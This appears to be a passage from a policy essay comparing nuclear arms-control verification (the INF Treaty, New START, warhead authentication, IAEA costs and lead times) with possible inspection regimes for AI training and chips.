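The inspections ended in 2001, and Russia later developed a banned cruise missile. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had first tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal, but Russia used the two together to develop the banned weapon.

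Baker estimates that about five years passed between the start of development and the first American accusation. He tentatively judges American monitoring adequate, because Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. That standard is reasonable for missiles, which a country has to build one at a time, but it would be a poor one for a weapon that its owner could copy in a few hours.

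The United States left the treaty in 2019. Finding the violation had not persuaded Russia to give up the missile.

### New START and its last years

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with a unique number for every missile, and they notified each other when weapons moved. Each could make 18 inspections a year.

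Ten of the 18 yearly inspections could include a warhead count. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile. The hosts opened its front end, keeping the warheads under a soft cover, and the inspectors counted the shapes. If Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random counts would have had a 65% chance of finding one in the first year and 88% over two years. If it had overloaded only 2% of them, the first-year chance would have been 18%, but cheating on that scale would hardly have changed the nuclear balance.

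These inspections showed the two governments how many weapons each had, but revealed little that would help an attacker, such as where those weapons would be in a war. The attacker hunting twelve submarines would have learned that there were twelve, and perhaps which were in port that day, but not where the others were. An earlier treaty, START I, did more to protect the location of forces. Baker notes that it let either side suspend nearly all verification in a crisis so that it could disperse its forces.

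The negotiators dropped the permanent monitors at factory gates, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful. They kept an exchange of missile-test data because some senators wanted it, though the chief American negotiator thought it unnecessary.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the limits. The United States then stopped sharing most of its own data. Each side could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024.

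New START expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. Perry World House (2026) attributes this to the war in Ukraine and American worries that the US arsenal was too small as China's grew. Effective inspections had let each side confirm that the other was complying, but they could not make either side want a new agreement.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

New START's inspectors counted covered objects without confirming that each was a real warhead. That was good enough because a fake would only have made a country's total look higher. But under a treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads, a country could hand over fakes and keep the real ones, so inspectors would need to confirm that a warhead was genuine without learning how it was built.

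One method puts a computer between the detector and the inspector. The detector measures the radiation, and the computer shows only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the computer, but the host worries that it stores secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that never records the secret at all:

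1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead, perhaps by taking one at random from a missile on duty, where a country is unlikely to keep a fake.
2. They send neutrons through it towards a grid of detectors. Suppose that at one point it lets 300 neutrons through.
3. Before the test, the host has secretly loaded the detector at that point with a count of 700, so the total comes to 1,000. The host loads every other detector in the same way.
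4. A real warhead of that type therefore gives 1,000 at every point, which reveals nothing about its design. A fake that lets 500 neutrons through at the first point gives 1,200 there.

A dishonest host could load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead under test. If the host has rigged one set, there is an even chance that the inspector will assign it to the reference warhead, where the total will be wrong. After five rounds, the chance of catching the trick is 97%.

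Researchers have tested the idea only on stand-ins. A 2016 experiment compared patterns of steel and aluminium cubes, and a 2018 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a related method on mock warheads containing depleted uranium. The simpler method, a device that shows a red or green light, has been tested on a real weapon component, in a demonstration American scientists gave to Russian visitors in 2000. Britain and Norway also built such a device and practised with harmless radioactive sources. No treaty has used either method to confirm that a warhead is genuine.

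Like the red and green lights, the "trusted cluster" proposed for AI releases only a pass or a fail. The neutron method is closer to a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Computer scientists invented these proofs in the 1980s, and the physicists borrowed the idea. Such a proof could, in principle, show that a model came from a declared training run without revealing the model or its data.

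Inspectors can compare a warhead with a reference warhead of the same type, but AI has no equivalent reference because each new model is meant to differ from every earlier one.

Daley adds that a proof limits only what the proof itself reveals. A rival could combine a series of pass results with power data, satellite images and job advertisements to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, and could reanalyze the stored data later with better AI. He wants the inspected side to be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not against a government trying to exploit them.

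### Cost and lead time

Baker studied nuclear inspections to draw lessons for AI. The cost of nuclear verification is modest. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and the network that monitors for nuclear tests costs about $100 million a year. Baker's rough estimates suggest that inspecting AI chips need not cost much more as a share of the world economy.

Under Baker's formula for random checks, if a violation takes 10,000 chips and inspectors sample from the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide, about 4,650 checks a year would give a 90% chance of picking at least one of the offending chips. For comparison, the IAEA verified 25,000 tamper-proof seals in 2019 and 2020, by Baker's count. But inspectors can sample only declared chips. The estimate also assumes that they can tell whether someone has used a chip to break the rules, and the hardware for that does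 not exist yet.

Lead times are more discouraging, because every strong nuclear regime grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers relied on satellites in 1972, began letting inspectors count medium-range missiles in 1988, and signed a treaty in 1991 that extended inspections to long-range missiles. The IAEA started with research reactors and expanded during the 1960s to all the nuclear facilities that a country declared.

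The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began looking seriously for undeclared nuclear sites only after it had missed some in Iraq. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. The IAEA then negotiated wider powers, but each country had to accept them separately, and many still have not.

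Baker concludes that governments should start with a limited AI regime that they can strengthen quickly when they have the political will. He notes that the strongest regime of each type has had no known major failure. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because few countries are known to have tried to cheat. The weaker IAEA system missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, inspectors investigated secret sites mainly because intelligence agencies told them where to look.

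The gradual approach works only if there is enough time. The superpowers took 15 years to move from satellite monitoring to on-site inspections, and scientists spent two decades designing the test-monitoring network. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, inspectors under a regime that developed that slowly would be checking for dangers that had long since changed.

### Missiles, pathogens and AI

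| | Missiles | Pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a large, visible site | Usually | No | To train a leading model, but not to adapt one |
| Looks like civilian work | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to copy | No | Yes, by growing more | Yes, almost instantly |
| Evidence of a violation | Flight tests, silos | Samples, outbreaks | Power use and records, but no residue |
| A count stays useful for | Years | Not long | Months for chips, less for ability |

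Training a leading model, like building missiles, requires large sites and specialised equipment. Inspectors could number the chips as they numbered missiles under New START, and watch a data centre's doors as they watched the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant. Governments have already accepted such checks on nuclear weapons, so it would be hard to argue that they are too intrusive for commercial data centres.

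A limit on computing would have the same weakness as the 1972 limit on launchers. Warheads multiplied under the launcher limit, and better methods would keep improving AI under a computing limit. The limit would still be worth having if it slowed the most dangerous work, but each government would need to watch what the other did within the rules, which the United States failed to do with multiple warheads.

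Adapting a finished model for military use is more like biological weapons work, which a government can also pass off as civilian research.

Some features of AI have no good parallel in either. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can find on a wall long afterwards, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for a training run. Unlike a missile, a model can improve after the inspectors leave, as soon as its owner gives it more computing time. AI would also help both inspectors and cheats, so a method that worked when the two governments signed a treaty might fail a year later.

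The submarine-hunting model is one of the hardest cases for inspectors because there is no residue to sample and no flight test to track. The closest precedent is the Soviet biological programme, which stayed largely hidden until one of its directors defected.
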